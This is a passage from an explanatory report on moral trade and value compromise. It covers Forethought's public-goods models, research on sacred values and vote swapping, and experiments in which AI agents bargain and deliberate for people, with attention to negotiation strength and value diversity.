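For two parties and an 80% hybrid, this is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, so each party goes from 0.5 to 0.8. A hundred parties could gain almost a hundredfold, but only if they found something nearly ideal for all hundred value systems. Forethought doubts that such an option would usually exist.

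Better technology could make hybrids harder to find. Today, people who care only about pleasure and people who care about satisfying preferences can both support better health care. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that this agreement may break down once each side can build exactly what it wants. A life designed for the most pleasure might be constant bliss with hardly any desires left, which the other side would consider a poor life. A compromise that is 80% as good as the best either side can build now might be only 1% as good as the best each could build later. With no compromise worth making, each side would build what it wanted separately, and the universe would be more varied than if both had kept to the hybrid.

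### Paying for what everyone values a little

The same formula can give much larger gains if many people share a use that each values only a little. In Forethought's example of a moral public good, each of a million galaxy owners values private projects (simulations of themselves) a thousand times as much as the shared good. If they all switch to the shared good, the value each person gets is multiplied by 1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1,000.

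A simple utility function shows when such an agreement is worthwhile:

*u* = *x* + *mg*

Here *x* is what a person spends on private projects, *g* is what everyone together spends on the shared good, and *m* is how much the person values a unit of the shared good compared with a unit of private projects. Someone who acts alone gives up 1 unit of private value for *m* units of shared value, which is a bad deal if *m* is less than 1. If *N* people agree to act together, each gives up one unit and gets *N* units of the shared good, which are worth *Nm*. They do at least as well as before if *Nm* ≥ 1, which means

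*N* ≥ 1/*m*

With *m* at one thousandth, a thousand people would break even, and with 1,001 people, each would gain a tenth of one percent. Because all their values are linear, they would be better off switching completely even for a gain that small, which would turn 1,001 different galaxies into 1,001 galaxies of the same thing.

A more realistic version of the model includes basic needs. Ten billion people have $100 trillion between them, and each has the utility function

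*u* = √*x* + 0.025*y* + 0.000000000005*g*

where *x* is now spending on basics such as food and shelter, *y* is spending on private projects and *g* is everyone's total spending on the shared good. Private projects are worth five billion times as much to a person as the shared good.

| Who decides | Basics | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler who owns everything | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
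| Ten billion people, no agreement | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people who agree | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Without an agreement, each person spends $400 on basics, because beyond that point another dollar does more good for them in private projects. With an agreement, everyone else matches each dollar a person gives to the shared good, for a total of $10 billion. That total is worth 0.05 to the person, twice as much as a dollar of private projects, so they stop funding private projects and cut their spending on basics to $100.

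Each person's utility rises from 260 to 505. In other words, everyone gives up all their private projects and doesn't quite double their utility.

Forethought chose these numbers for illustration. It thinks it quite plausible that people will value private goods a few thousand or a few million times as much as shared ones, and somewhat plausible that the ratio will be in the billions. An agreement might then need anywhere from a few thousand to several billion people to be worthwhile. This is one reason Forethought wants power to be spread widely.

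Under the agreement, all ten billion people fund the same thing, but their values don't blend. Each would still prefer their own private projects and would go back to them if the agreement collapsed.

The result might not be completely uniform, because people can have more in common with some groups than with others. Forethought imagines a nationalist who values private projects at 1, national benefit at 0.01, and a good that everyone values at 0.0001. An agreement with a billion fellow nationals multiplies the nationalist's value by 1 billion × 0.01 = 10 million, while an agreement with all ten billion people multiplies it by only 10 billion × 0.0001 = 1 million. If everyone belonged to one of ten such nations, they would end up with ten kinds of shared good, compared with ten billion private projects without agreements.

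Variety also depends on which values people share. If they all want a universe full of different civilisations, an agreement would produce one, but if they all want one particular kind of pleasure, it would produce endless copies of that. Forethought argues that once enough people care about a shared good even slightly, what the good is may matter more than how much they care about it. People might, for example, agree to punish wrongdoers far too harshly. If they had no values in common, they could not make this kind of agreement.

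### Avoiding the bill

The economist Milton Friedman described the basic difficulty in 1962, as Forethought notes. He wrote that everyone might be willing to help relieve poverty if everyone else did too, but might give less without that assurance.

In the example with a million galaxies, a person who keeps the agreement gets 1,000 units of value. Someone who breaks it while everyone else keeps it gets 999.999 units from the others' galaxies and 1 from their own, or about 1,001. Breaking the agreement gains a person only about 0.1%, but everyone has the same incentive to do it.

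One remedy is an assurance contract, under which nobody contributes unless enough people sign. If everyone has to sign, nobody can benefit without contributing, but a single stubborn or confused person can block the contract. If only 90% have to sign, each person can hope to be among the 10% who benefit without contributing, and a signature matters only if it brings the total to 90%.

Forethought calculated how often such contracts would succeed if everyone decided at the same time, without knowing what the others would do. In one case, 1,000 people each value the shared good 1% as much as private goods. Each person is indifferent between signing and not signing when everyone has about an 89.5% chance of signing, and the contract then succeeds only about a third of the time. Larger populations succeed more often, but only if the gains are enormous. With 100 million people who value the shared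 good 0.1% as much as private goods, the contract succeeds 99% of the time. If they value it only 0.001% as much, it succeeds about once in 100,000 attempts, even though each signer would get $900 of value for $1.

Other voluntary schemes have similar weaknesses. An organiser could promise signers a small payment if the contract fails, but people are mostly tempted to hold back because they hope it will succeed without them. An organiser could also match people's donations, but would need outside money. The economists Saijo and Yamato proved in 2010 that, for some kinds of one-off scheme, no voluntary design can guarantee that everyone will contribute. Forethought has spent less time on schemes with several rounds, in which people could see who had already paid, and thinks some might work.

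AI might improve the reliability of contracts that take effect only if everyone invited signs, because an organiser who could read people's values accurately would invite only those who were sure to accept. But people would then have a reason to change their values before they had agreed to anything. A man who expects an invitation could edit himself to stop caring about the shared good. The organiser would leave him out, the others would contribute, and he would get what he originally wanted without contributing. If everyone did this, nobody would contribute or care about the shared good, and only private values would be left.

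The organiser could respond by promising to include everyone who had ever cared about the good. A person who stopped caring would then refuse to sign and ruin the contract, so nobody would want to edit themselves. But this works only if the organiser makes the promise before people edit themselves, and they may try to do so first. Forethought suspects that the problem may have no complete solution.

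For this reason it favours taxation, with power spread widely and a government that can make people pay for the shared goods they vote for. In the model with ten billion people, everyone would vote for a tax of 99%. Goldstein and Salib's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) gives another reason to expect democracies to fund such goods. A dictator can stay in power by paying off a few generals, but an elected leader needs the support of about half the voters, and paying off that many people individually would cost more than providing something that benefits all of them.

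Real voters would differ more than the people in the model, and taxes would force some to pay for things they didn't care about. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that a majority might also ban things that it didn't much want but a minority valued highly, such as psychedelic drugs, which most rich countries prohibit. A government strong enough to make people pay their share would probably also be strong enough to stop them from living in unusual ways.

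Some agents might cooperate without any contract or tax. The universe may be large enough to contain huge numbers of distant agents who reason much as people on Earth do but can never meet or affect them. According to evidential decision theory, people should judge a choice partly by what it tells them about the world, including how similar agents probably choose. Someone who gives resources to a widely shared good then has evidence that many distant agents are doing the same, and benefits by their own standards from all those contributions. Spending on private projects instead is evidence that the others are spending on *their* private projects, which are usually worthless to that person. The gain depends on the ratio of similar agents who share the common value to those who share the private one. Forethought calls this evidential cooperation in large worlds and thinks the gain could be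 enormous, even for a dictator with nobody on Earth to bargain with. It also removes the temptation to avoid contributing, because anyone who holds back has evidence that the others are holding back too. But it requires people to accept a disputed theory of rational choice, and the Forethought researchers who make the argument disagree about how large the gain would be.

### When people don't respond to a bargain

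All these results assume that people will spend much more on a shared good if an agreement makes it cheap, but they may not. Forethought notes that people who learn that a charity is far more effective than they thought rarely give it a much larger share of their income. They behave as if they had set aside a fixed fraction of their money for good causes, regardless of what it achieves.

A person might behave like this because of a bargain between their own goals. Suppose one part of a person cares only about private projects and another only about the shared good, and both have linear values. If the two parts divide the person's budget by Nash's rule, each gets half, as two parties dividing a uniform resource would. The split stays the same even if a million other people would match every contribution, because multiplying one side's gains by a million doesn't change which split gives the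 largest product. If a million people were like this, half of every galaxy would still go to private projects. A person who added the two values together would have given up the private half. So how people combine their own goals could affect how varied the universe is as much as any deal between them does.

Spreading power can reduce spending on shared goods. Suppose there are 1,000 units of resources, and each person has a private use for only one unit. A single ruler would keep one unit and spend 999 on the shared good. If 100 people had ten units each, they would keep 100 units and spend 900. An agreement wouldn't change this if each person valued a unit spent on the shared good less than a hundredth as much as their private unit. In some other cases where values have diminishing returns, Forethought found that a large group with an agreement would fund the shared good most, followed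 by a single ruler, then a large group without an agreement. In every case it checked, making agreements possible either increased spending on the shared good or left it unchanged. But it only checked a few kinds of values, and is unsure how general the results are.

### Whether specialisation makes up for linear values

Goldstein and Salib object that the pessimistic argument about linear values treats the stock of resources as fixed. Two civilisations with nothing in common can still both use faster spacecraft and better computers. One could specialise in propulsion while the other worked out how to turn matter into computers, and they could exchange what they learned. Both could gain even if one was better at everything, because each could concentrate on the work where its advantage was largest or its disadvantage smallest.

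Suppose each of two technologies takes a civilisation 50 years to develop. Two civilisations working alone would each need 100 years to develop both, but if they divided the work and shared the results, they would both have the two technologies after 50. Goldstein and Salib point out that delay matters because more of the universe becomes unreachable every year. The value of saving 50 years depends on how fast this happens. If a billionth of the galaxies became unreachable each year, the two civilisations would save only one part in 20 million of them.

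Innovation could matter far more. If the civilisations exchanged discoveries that let every galaxy support twice as much of whatever its owner wanted, both would double their value. That is as much as two equal parties could gain from a perfect hybrid, and further discoveries could double their value again. But while galaxies are still unclaimed, a civilisation that sells faster engines helps a rival claim them first. The two would probably need to agree on how to divide the galaxies before they could safely share discoveries.

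If instead every galaxy already had an owner and everyone knew the best way to use it, two civilisations with linear values would have nothing left to teach each other. If the galaxies were also all alike, and no hybrid use served both sets of values well, one civilisation could again gain only what the other lost. Goldstein and Salib accept that innovations might eventually run out, but they also cite an argument that discovery may never end because each new science leads to more.

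The two sides are also partly measuring different things. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the future with the best feasible one. Suppose a civilisation with linear values has half the galaxies and scores 50, when the most it could get from all of them is 100. If better technology doubles what every galaxy can produce, the civilisation will be twice as well off, with a score of 100, but that will still be only half of the new maximum of 200. So Goldstein and Salib are right that such civilisations can gain a great deal from trade while they still have things to discover. But these gains wouldn't bring both civilisations close to the best future by their own standards, whereas dividing the galaxies did that for the utilitarians and their neighbours in the Milky Way.

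Exchanging technology has an advantage over hybrids and moral public goods in preserving variety, because the two civilisations don't have to agree on a shared use for anything. Each can use the same engines and computers to fill its own galaxies with whatever it values.

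## How people respond to trades and compromises over values

The models of the far future assume that any party would give up something it values, such as a galaxy, for enough of something else. But many people say they hold some values that they wouldn't trade for anything. Psychologists call these sacred values, though they needn't be religious. A community treats a value as sacred if it considers the value infinitely important and thinks it wrong even to weigh it against ordinary goods.

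### Offering money for sacred things

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) asked 127 students from campus political groups, ranging from libertarians to Marxists, to rate their outrage at fourteen kinds of purchase on a seven-point scale. Five were routine, such as buying food or hiring a lawyer. The other nine included buying votes, body parts, adoption rights and a substitute to serve one's prison sentence. Outrage averaged 2.68 for the routine purchases and 4.48 for the others. The libertarians hardly minded any of them, while the Marxists disliked even some of the routine ones. The study included only about a dozen libertarians and a dozen Marxists, but this suggests that what counts as sacred depends on the community.

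In a second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, who runs a hospital. In one version, he must choose which of two dying boys gets the only available liver, which Tetlock and colleagues call a tragic trade-off because it sets one life against another. In the other, he can spend $1 million on a liver transplant for five-year-old Johnny or on equipment and salaries, which they call a taboo trade-off because it sets a life against money. People were angry if Robert chose the equipment. They were also more outraged if he saved Johnny after long reflection (a score of 3.43) than if he saved him at once (1.51). When Robert had to choose between two boys, people thought better of him for taking his time.

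These cases were imaginary, and the people judging them had nothing at stake. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, put similar questions to people living with the conflict in question. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Everyone in the experiments opposed the proposed compromises, but only some were absolutists, who rejected them however great the benefit to their people. Absolutists made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and about 80% of the refugees.

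Each person then judged one of three versions of a peace deal, chosen at random. In one set of deals for settlers, the basic version had Israel give up 99% of the West Bank and accept a Palestinian state, but not take in any refugees. The second version added $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. In the third, the Palestinians instead gave up their claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them. This concession was supposed to change nothing in practice, since the basic deal already kept the refugees out of Israel.

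The sweetener made people who weren't absolutists less angry and less supportive of violent opposition, as an economist would expect, but it made absolutists more so on both counts. Absolutists weren't objecting only to cash, because in some versions the added benefit was a life free from war and terrorism, and that backfired too.

The symbolic concession had the opposite effect on absolutists. It cut the odds that a settler would strongly support violence against the deal to about a quarter of those under the basic version. Among the students, it roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust. People were no more confident that a deal with the concession would be carried out, so an expectation that it would last does not seem to explain the effect. Two men interviewed also wanted a symbolic concession from the other side before discussing anything material. A Hamas spokesman said that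 talks about the right of return could start once Israel apologised for 1948, and a retired Israeli general said that Israel could deal with Hamas once it recognised a Jewish state.

The deals were still hypothetical, so nobody had to turn down a real payment. But the backfire appears when comparing absolutists who were randomly assigned to see different versions, which makes it hard to explain by saying that absolutists are angrier people in general.

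*Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (Dehghani, Atran and colleagues, 2010) found a less consistent pattern in an online survey of 1,997 Iranians. The survey described a deal in which Iran and Israel would both give up their nuclear programmes. Some versions added $40 billion for Iran, and others threatened it with more sanctions if it refused. Of the people asked about nuclear energy, 14% said Iran shouldn't stop its programme however great the benefits. Among them, adding either the money or the threat lowered approval of the deal and raised the anger they expected other Iranians to feel. Of those asked about nuclear weapons, 13% gave the same answer, but neither the money nor the threat changed their reactions.

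Dehghani and colleagues suggest that energy had become tied to sovereignty and national pride in a way that weapons had not. That is plausible, but only 75 people in the survey treated weapons as sacred, the difference between the two experiments wasn't statistically significant, and the drop in approval over energy was only just significant. So the backfire effect has appeared in several populations, but its size is uncertain and the two projects shared several researchers. *What Sustains Wars*, a more recent review from this line of research, still warns that trying to buy off committed fighters could backfire, but accepts that cost-benefit calculation also plays a large part in conflicts.

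### What people call a fair compromise

Most disputes don't involve anything sacred, and in those the parties need a rule for dividing what there is. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked people to choose between the results of two rules already discussed for mergers. One is to pick the option with the largest sum of utilities. The other is Nash's rule, which they treat as contractualist, meaning that it is meant to find an option all the parties could agree to.

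In a typical scenario, a health department could cut the cost of a medical visit for three groups of equal size. One proposal saved two of the groups $101 per visit and the third group $1. Another saved every group $51. The first has the larger sum of savings (203 against 153), while the second has the larger product (about 133,000 against 10,000). Other scenarios used waiting days, travel time or years of life. People chose which of three proposals was the "best compromise".

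When the rules gave different results and people saw only the numbers, 54% of answers matched Nash's rule and 17% matched the largest sum. Guessing would have matched each rule 33% of the time. When people also saw charts of the proposals, 67% to 76% of answers matched Nash's rule, even with a chart designed to make the sum easy to see.

People who gave these answers may still accept adding up utilities, because the scenarios gave outcomes in dollars, days and years, and the first $51 may be worth more to a group than the next $50. As Moore and colleagues point out, adding up the *logarithms* of the outcomes always picks the same option as Nash's rule, so a utilitarian who thought the benefits had diminishing value could have given the same answers. A sum with a moderate penalty for inequality also never picked a different option from Nash's rule in the scenarios used to compare them. The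 experiment does show that people dislike a compromise that leaves one group with almost nothing for the sake of a larger total, and a merged agent with a linear formula may choose such a compromise.

The participants were also unusual. All of them lived in the United States, and only a fifth of the 3,239 people who took the qualifying test passed it. They were judging as outsiders, and someone in one of the groups that stood to save $101 might have found the larger sum more appealing.

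Moore and colleagues gave the same scenarios to language models. GPT-4's answers favoured Nash's rule over the sum even more strongly than people's did. But when both rules favoured the same proposal, which most people who saw charts picked, GPT-4 did no better than guessing in the simpler scenarios unless the prompt described how Nash's rule works. It did better in scenarios with more varied numbers. Claude 3 performed about as well as GPT-4, and smaller models did worse. GPT-4 could apply either rule when told to, so it seems to have had trouble recognising what a question about compromise called for. Both models are now several generations old, so these results are weak evidence of how current models would answer.

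The choice of rule doesn't always matter. In a large collection of everyday moral dilemmas, Moore and colleagues found that the two rules led to different answers about 15% of the time. In data from a worldwide survey about whom a driverless car should save, the rules differed less than 1% of the time.

### Swapping votes

Vote swapping is the closest thing to moral trade that large numbers of people have tried. Most of the figures below come from the organisers, and some of those for 2000 are estimates.

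| Exchange | What people swapped | Sign-ups | People matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven US websites, 2000 | Gore votes in safe states for Nader supporters' votes in swing states | about 36,000 | about 32,000 |
| Balanced Rebellion, US, 2016 | A Clinton vote and a Trump vote for two Libertarian votes | about 66,000 | about 62,000 |
| TrumpTraders, US, 2016 | Clinton votes in safe states for third-party supporters' votes in swing states | over 45,000 | not known |
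| SwapYourVote, US, 2024 | Two protest votes in safe states for one Harris vote in a swing state | about 15,000 | not known |

Balanced Rebellion resembled Rebecca and Christopher's deal over gun charities, because the two votes would otherwise have cancelled out. In the Nader swaps, by contrast, a Gore supporter in Massachusetts lost almost nothing by voting for Nader. As *Nader's Traders vs. State Regulators* explains, the swappers wanted Nader to reach the 5% of the national vote that would bring his party federal funding. About 1,400 of the swaps included a promise to vote for Gore in Florida, which he lost by 537 votes.

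Law was the most visible obstacle. Eight days before the 2000 election, California's secretary of state threatened the owners of one vote-swapping site with criminal prosecution for "corruption of the voting process", and two of the larger sites closed immediately. *First Amendment Right To Create Vote Swap Site* quotes at length from the 2007 appeals court ruling that the US constitution protected the swaps. The court distinguished them from vote buying because nobody made a private profit, and swappers could gain only a slightly better chance of the election result they wanted.

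The students in the study by Tetlock and colleagues would probably have recognised that distinction. They found selling votes for money offensive, but trading one vote for another exchanges things of the same kind. But when the full appeals court declined to rehear the case, the dissenters argued that swapping was a form of buying.

Legal trouble can't fully explain why the exchanges were small, since they stayed small after the ruling. The ballot is secret, so neither side can check how the other voted. The court listed other ways to cheat, such as swapping the same vote several times or pretending to live in a swing state, though it found no evidence that anyone had done so. Swaps are also useful only in close elections, and usually only when some people badly want to support a third candidate.

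One experiment measured how much the trust problems Ord describes matter in practice. In 2016 the political scientist Alexander Coppock worked with TrumpTraders, which randomly left some of 4,500 third-party supporters in swing states without a partner. Some 57% of those with a partner voted for Clinton, compared with 25% of those without one. A match thus raised the chance of a Clinton vote by 32 percentage points, so it took about three matches to gain her one extra vote. That could still be a good deal for a Clinton supporter in a safe state, whose own vote would have changed nothing, but it would be a poor one if each side had to give up something it cared about.

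Exchanges of donations across opposed causes have even less of a record, since Repledge never matched any.

### What refusing to trade protects, and what it costs

If a person will never sell something, others have little reason to bid for it. Refusing to sell can also discourage threats. If sanctions only make their targets more resistant, as they seemed to with some of the Iranians, a government that knows this has less reason to impose them. Refusal also keeps people from selling off a value in small pieces, each of which might look like a good bargain on its own.

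It may also keep people from weakening a value they hold themselves. Ruttan and Nordgren's *Instrumental Use Erodes Sacred Values* (2021) reports that after people saw someone use a sacred value as a means to something else, they held it less sacred, gave less willingly to related causes and resisted trade-offs less. Tetlock and colleagues had found almost the reverse. Mainstream students who had just read about taboo purchases were more willing to campaign against the sale of adoption rights. Ruttan and Nordgren explain the difference partly by outrage. An offer to buy a sacred thing angers people into defending it, whereas ordinary instrumental use arouses less anger and comes to seem normal.

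If that is right, a polite market in moral favours could wear down the traders' values more than crude bribes would. Paul and Victoria's friendly arrangement would be more likely to erode values than an offer of $1 billion a year for the West Bank. But this is a guess about what happens over many years. The settlers, refugees, students and Iranians in the surveys were responding to deals they had only just read, so the results don't show whether someone who accepted a compromise would still hold the original value ten years later.

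Sacred values are also easier to keep in a contract than in a merger. Two parties can sign a contract that leaves out the holy land and covers everything else. If they merge their values into a weighted sum, they have to give the land a number. If the number is finite, enough of something else will outweigh it, and whoever manages the merged values will eventually sell the land. If it is infinite, even a tiny chance of gaining the land will outweigh everything the other party wants. A party that would never trade the land therefore has a strong reason not to merge.

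Refusing to compromise can leave both sides worse off, though. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* used representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians to value 256 possible peace deals, and both publics valued 55 of them above the status quo. The most popular deals included freedom of movement for everyone, open access to holy sites, prisoner releases and recognition of Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people. These valuations are for whole populations, so absolutists on either side may have disliked many of the 55. But if their opposition blocks all of them, both peoples are left with a status quo they value less.

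Even an absolutist for whom peace and prosperity were never the point has a reason to compromise if refusing also means losing more of what they hold sacred. Suppose the hospital's $1 million would have bought equipment that saved three other children. People who condemn Robert for even considering the trade are defending the idea that life has no price, but acting on that idea means two more children die, which someone who holds life sacred should count as a loss.

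### What people might let a delegate agree to

An AI delegate would meet this problem constantly, because it could look through thousands of possible deals, and some would involve giving up things its principal considers too important to trade. The reaction to Robert suggests that people might object even if the delegate turned those deals down, because they might want it to do so at once, without working out what the deals were worth. The simplest way to arrange this is to ask people beforehand which things they would refuse to give up however great the benefits, much as Dehghani and colleagues did.

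But a delegate that took those answers literally and refused to discuss the issue would miss the only kind of deal that reduced absolutists' opposition in the Israeli-Palestinian surveys. These respondents said that no benefit could justify a compromise, but they objected much less to one that came with an apology or a matching sacrifice. The delegate would do better to refuse money and bring symbolic offers back to its principal. It probably couldn't make such concessions itself, since an apology that two programs negotiated might not mean much to anyone.

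The vote swappers of 2000 already divided the work in roughly this way. On the two sites in the California case, software found each person a partner, but the pair then had to exchange emails and decide for themselves whether to trust each other and promise to swap. Each person had only one vote at stake, and it is hard to say whether people would leave more or less of the decision to software in a bargain over something they cared about far more.

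## What happens when AI agents bargain and deliberate

In December 2025, 69 employees of the AI company Anthropic had AI agents trade personal belongings for them, such as a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. The company's language model, Claude, first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how their agent should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack, and the employees could not intervene or approve deals beforehand. Afterwards, the employees brought in the items and exchanged them.

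Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Of the participants asked, 46% said they would pay for such a service. One participant's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned.

### What a stronger negotiator is worth

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, with the same people and belongings, but only one copy's deals counted. In that copy and one other, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. An Opus agent sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than a Haiku agent, and as a buyer it paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so each advantage was roughly an eighth of that. People with Opus also completed about two more deals than people with Haiku.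 In one case, the same buyer got the same broken folding bike for $65 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku did.

The people who did worse didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of Opus deals at 4.05 on average and Haiku deals at 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them, a split that could easily be due to chance. A few dollars may have mattered less to them than getting something they liked.

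The stakes would be higher if the agents were bargaining over how much of a territory stays wild. A party whose agent keeps accepting too little ends up with fewer resources to act on its values. If nobody notices, a value system could lose most of its influence through a long series of deals that all seemed fair.

### Whether a delegate carries its principal's differences

Participants had very different ideas about how to bargain. One wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice, and another told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". These instructions made no detectable difference. Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but almost all of this was because those sellers had set higher asking prices in their interviews. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more on average, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

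The agents could follow instructions about style. One participant, Rowan, asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and his agent wiped away tears and tipped its dusty hat throughout the negotiations. An agent can therefore adopt the style its principal wants and still bargain much like the other agents. The information about what people wanted and the prices they named did affect the results.

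This suggests that a delegate may represent its principal's goals better than it represents the principal's attitude to compromise. That would be a problem for the absolutists in the surveys of Israelis and Palestinians, because they differed from other people mainly in what they refused to trade at all. A delegate that treated such a refusal as a bargaining style might reach the same settlement for them as for everyone else. *Project Deal* didn't test this, because its participants weren't trading anything they held sacred.

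The result is also weaker than it looks. The figures for aggressive buyers are compatible with anything from a saving of about $3 to an extra cost of about $4, so an aggressive instruction could have saved a buyer as much as the stronger model did without the experiment detecting it. Anthropic didn't assign the instructions at random, and it relied on Claude to judge which interviews were aggressive.

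Imas, Lee and Misra's *Agentic Interactions* (2026) points the other way. In its experiment, people wrote their own instructions for agents that bought and sold on their behalf. The outcomes varied at least as much as when people negotiated with each other directly. A person's gender and personality helped predict how well their agent did, even though the agent had no information about either.

Both results could be right. Anthropic looked for the effect of one trait, aggressiveness, after an interview with Claude had turned each person's wishes into a prompt. *Agentic Interactions* looked for any trace of the author in instructions that people had written themselves, which left more room for personal differences. But some of those differences, such as skill at directing an agent, had little to do with values, so two people with the same goals could still get very different results.

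### Similar gains from different conduct

In *Project Deal*, nobody knew exactly what each item was worth to each person, so Anthropic couldn't calculate how much value the agents had left unclaimed. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by assigning the values themselves. They recruited 216 people to play a trading game in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, while each player had a private value between 10 cents and $1 for every other colour.

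Suppose a blue chip is worth 20 cents to one player and 90 cents to another, while a green chip is worth 50 cents to both. If the first player gives the second a blue chip for a green one, the first gains 30 cents and the second gains 40. Players took turns proposing such swaps, three times each, and the human players could earn their gains in real money.

Qian and colleagues then gave the same starting positions to groups of language models and to groups of Bayesian agents, programs written for this game. A Bayesian agent keeps a list of the values the other players might have. It proposes the swap with the highest expected gain for itself, then crosses off values that don't fit the other players' responses.

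For each game, Qian and colleagues calculated the largest total gain that would leave nobody worse off than at the start. The Bayesian agents achieved 74% to 80% of that gain, depending on the number of colours. People and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, achieved between 54% and 69%, and with three colours they were almost equal, at 59% and 62% respectively. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 42% to 45%. Prompting the language models to consider several offers before choosing one didn't help much.

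People and GPT-4o reached similar totals in different ways. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, and many said afterwards that they had tried to be fair. The language models often gave away more chips than they requested, sometimes at a loss, and other language models usually accepted. This left GPT-4o agents without chips they needed for better trades later. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they gave, and their offers were often refused.

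Every group contained only one kind of player, so the games couldn't show whether generous agents lose out to less generous ones. When one GPT-4o agent gave too much, another GPT-4o agent received it, so the group's total didn't fall. In a mixed group, the gift might go to a Bayesian agent that gave nothing back. Qian and colleagues warn that models like GPT-4o could be exploited, but they didn't test this, and newer models may be less generous. If this generosity persists, people whose delegates run on accommodating models could lose resources to people whose delegates don't, whatever either group values.

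### Contracts and mediators

Few experiments have compared different kinds of bargain, but *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes close. It tested six language models in four games where each player is tempted to let the others down. In the best-known of these, the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3.

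A contract can remove the temptation to defect by making a lone defector give the other player 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 1 point, less than the 2 points from cooperating. A mediator can achieve the same result by making the players' moves for them. It cooperates if both players delegate to it and defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. In the experiment, the models drafted the contracts and mediators and voted on which to use.

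Tewolde and colleagues scored each arrangement on a scale from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates). They also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to whichever models scored best.

| Arrangement | Six models equally common | After users switch to better models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Changing partners with a visible record | 23–32% | Not measured |
| Repeated games with the same partners | 59% | 99% |
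| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Contracts did better than mediators at first, mainly because two of the weaker models, GPT-4o and a small Qwen model, often failed to delegate. The difference disappeared when better models replaced them. This fits the argument that good contracts can match what a joint decision-maker would achieve, at least in simple games where nothing unexpected happens.

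But the mediator only loosely resembles a merged agent, because its plan is fixed and public, it makes one move, and the players keep their own goals afterwards. Tewolde and colleagues also told every model to maximize its own points, so the players competed for the same thing instead of disagreeing about what was worth having. Each game offered either a contract or a mediator, so no model had to choose between them.

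### Agents that start out alike

Researchers usually study values by writing a different value system into each agent's instructions and seeing whether the differences last. The agents may end up alike for reasons other than bargaining. They may run on the same model, which gives similar answers whatever its instructions, or they may conform to what others say in conversation. Their becoming more alike is evidence that bargaining blends values only if making a deal caused it.

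Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Alignment*, measured how much difference there was to begin with. They told agents to answer as typical members of 19 national cultures and gave them 223 questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. They tested 18 models. The difference between two agents is

*D* = 100 × √(Σ(*x* − *y*)²) / √(ΣΔ²)

where *x* and *y* are the two agents' answers to a question, Δ is the largest difference the question allows, and both sums run over all the questions. Suppose there are only two questions, each with answers from 1 to 4. If one agent answers 1 and 2 and another answers 2 and 4, the difference is 100 × √5/√18, or about 53. A group's diversity is the average over all its pairs.

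The main test used agents for Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand. The most common human answers in those five countries had a diversity score of 44. When all five agents ran on the same model, scores ranged from 20 to 36 and averaged about 29. Newer models weren't reliably better. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, scored 25, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was nine months older, had the best score. Some of this diversity was noise, because random variation in the answers alone produced scores of 7 to 15.

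Using different models for different agents helped only a little. Xu and colleagues checked all nearly 1.9 million ways to assign the 18 models to the five countries. The most diverse combination beat the best single model by only 1.65 points and still fell about 6 points short of the human score. Sharing one model is therefore only part of the problem, since models from competing companies also seem to have a good deal in common. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) likewise found that models' answers cluster tightly at the edge of the range of human values, unlike those of any human group.

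This could affect what a society of agents decides. In a second test, Xu and colleagues asked groups of agents to vote on 13 kinds of public project, from health to migration. Groups with low diversity concentrated their votes on a few projects, while groups with high diversity spread theirs much more widely. The groups also differed in which countries they represented, so diversity may not have been the only cause.

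Conversation is a harder test than a questionnaire because an agent has to maintain its values while it argues. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) created about 1,200 characters based on real survey respondents and had them discuss topics such as water limits for farmers and the retirement age. A separate AI model judged which values each character expressed. In the characters' first two conversations, only 44% of those played by GPT-4o clearly expressed the values they were supposed to have, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 32% for Gemma 4, a small open model.

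After about six conversations each, only 2% to 6% of the characters had drifted from where they started. But many had never taken on their assigned values. They spoke with the model's usual values from the beginning, so they had little room to drift toward them. The model also distorted the mix of values across the population. About 20% of the characters were supposed to have moderate values on both of the study's scales, but only 7% to 13% did by the end.

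### Agents that come to agree by talking

Xu and colleagues also tested whether interaction makes agents more alike. They showed each agent the other four agents' answers to a question and then asked the question again. After one round, diversity fell in all six models, by 1.27 points on average, and it didn't recover in any of them over five rounds.

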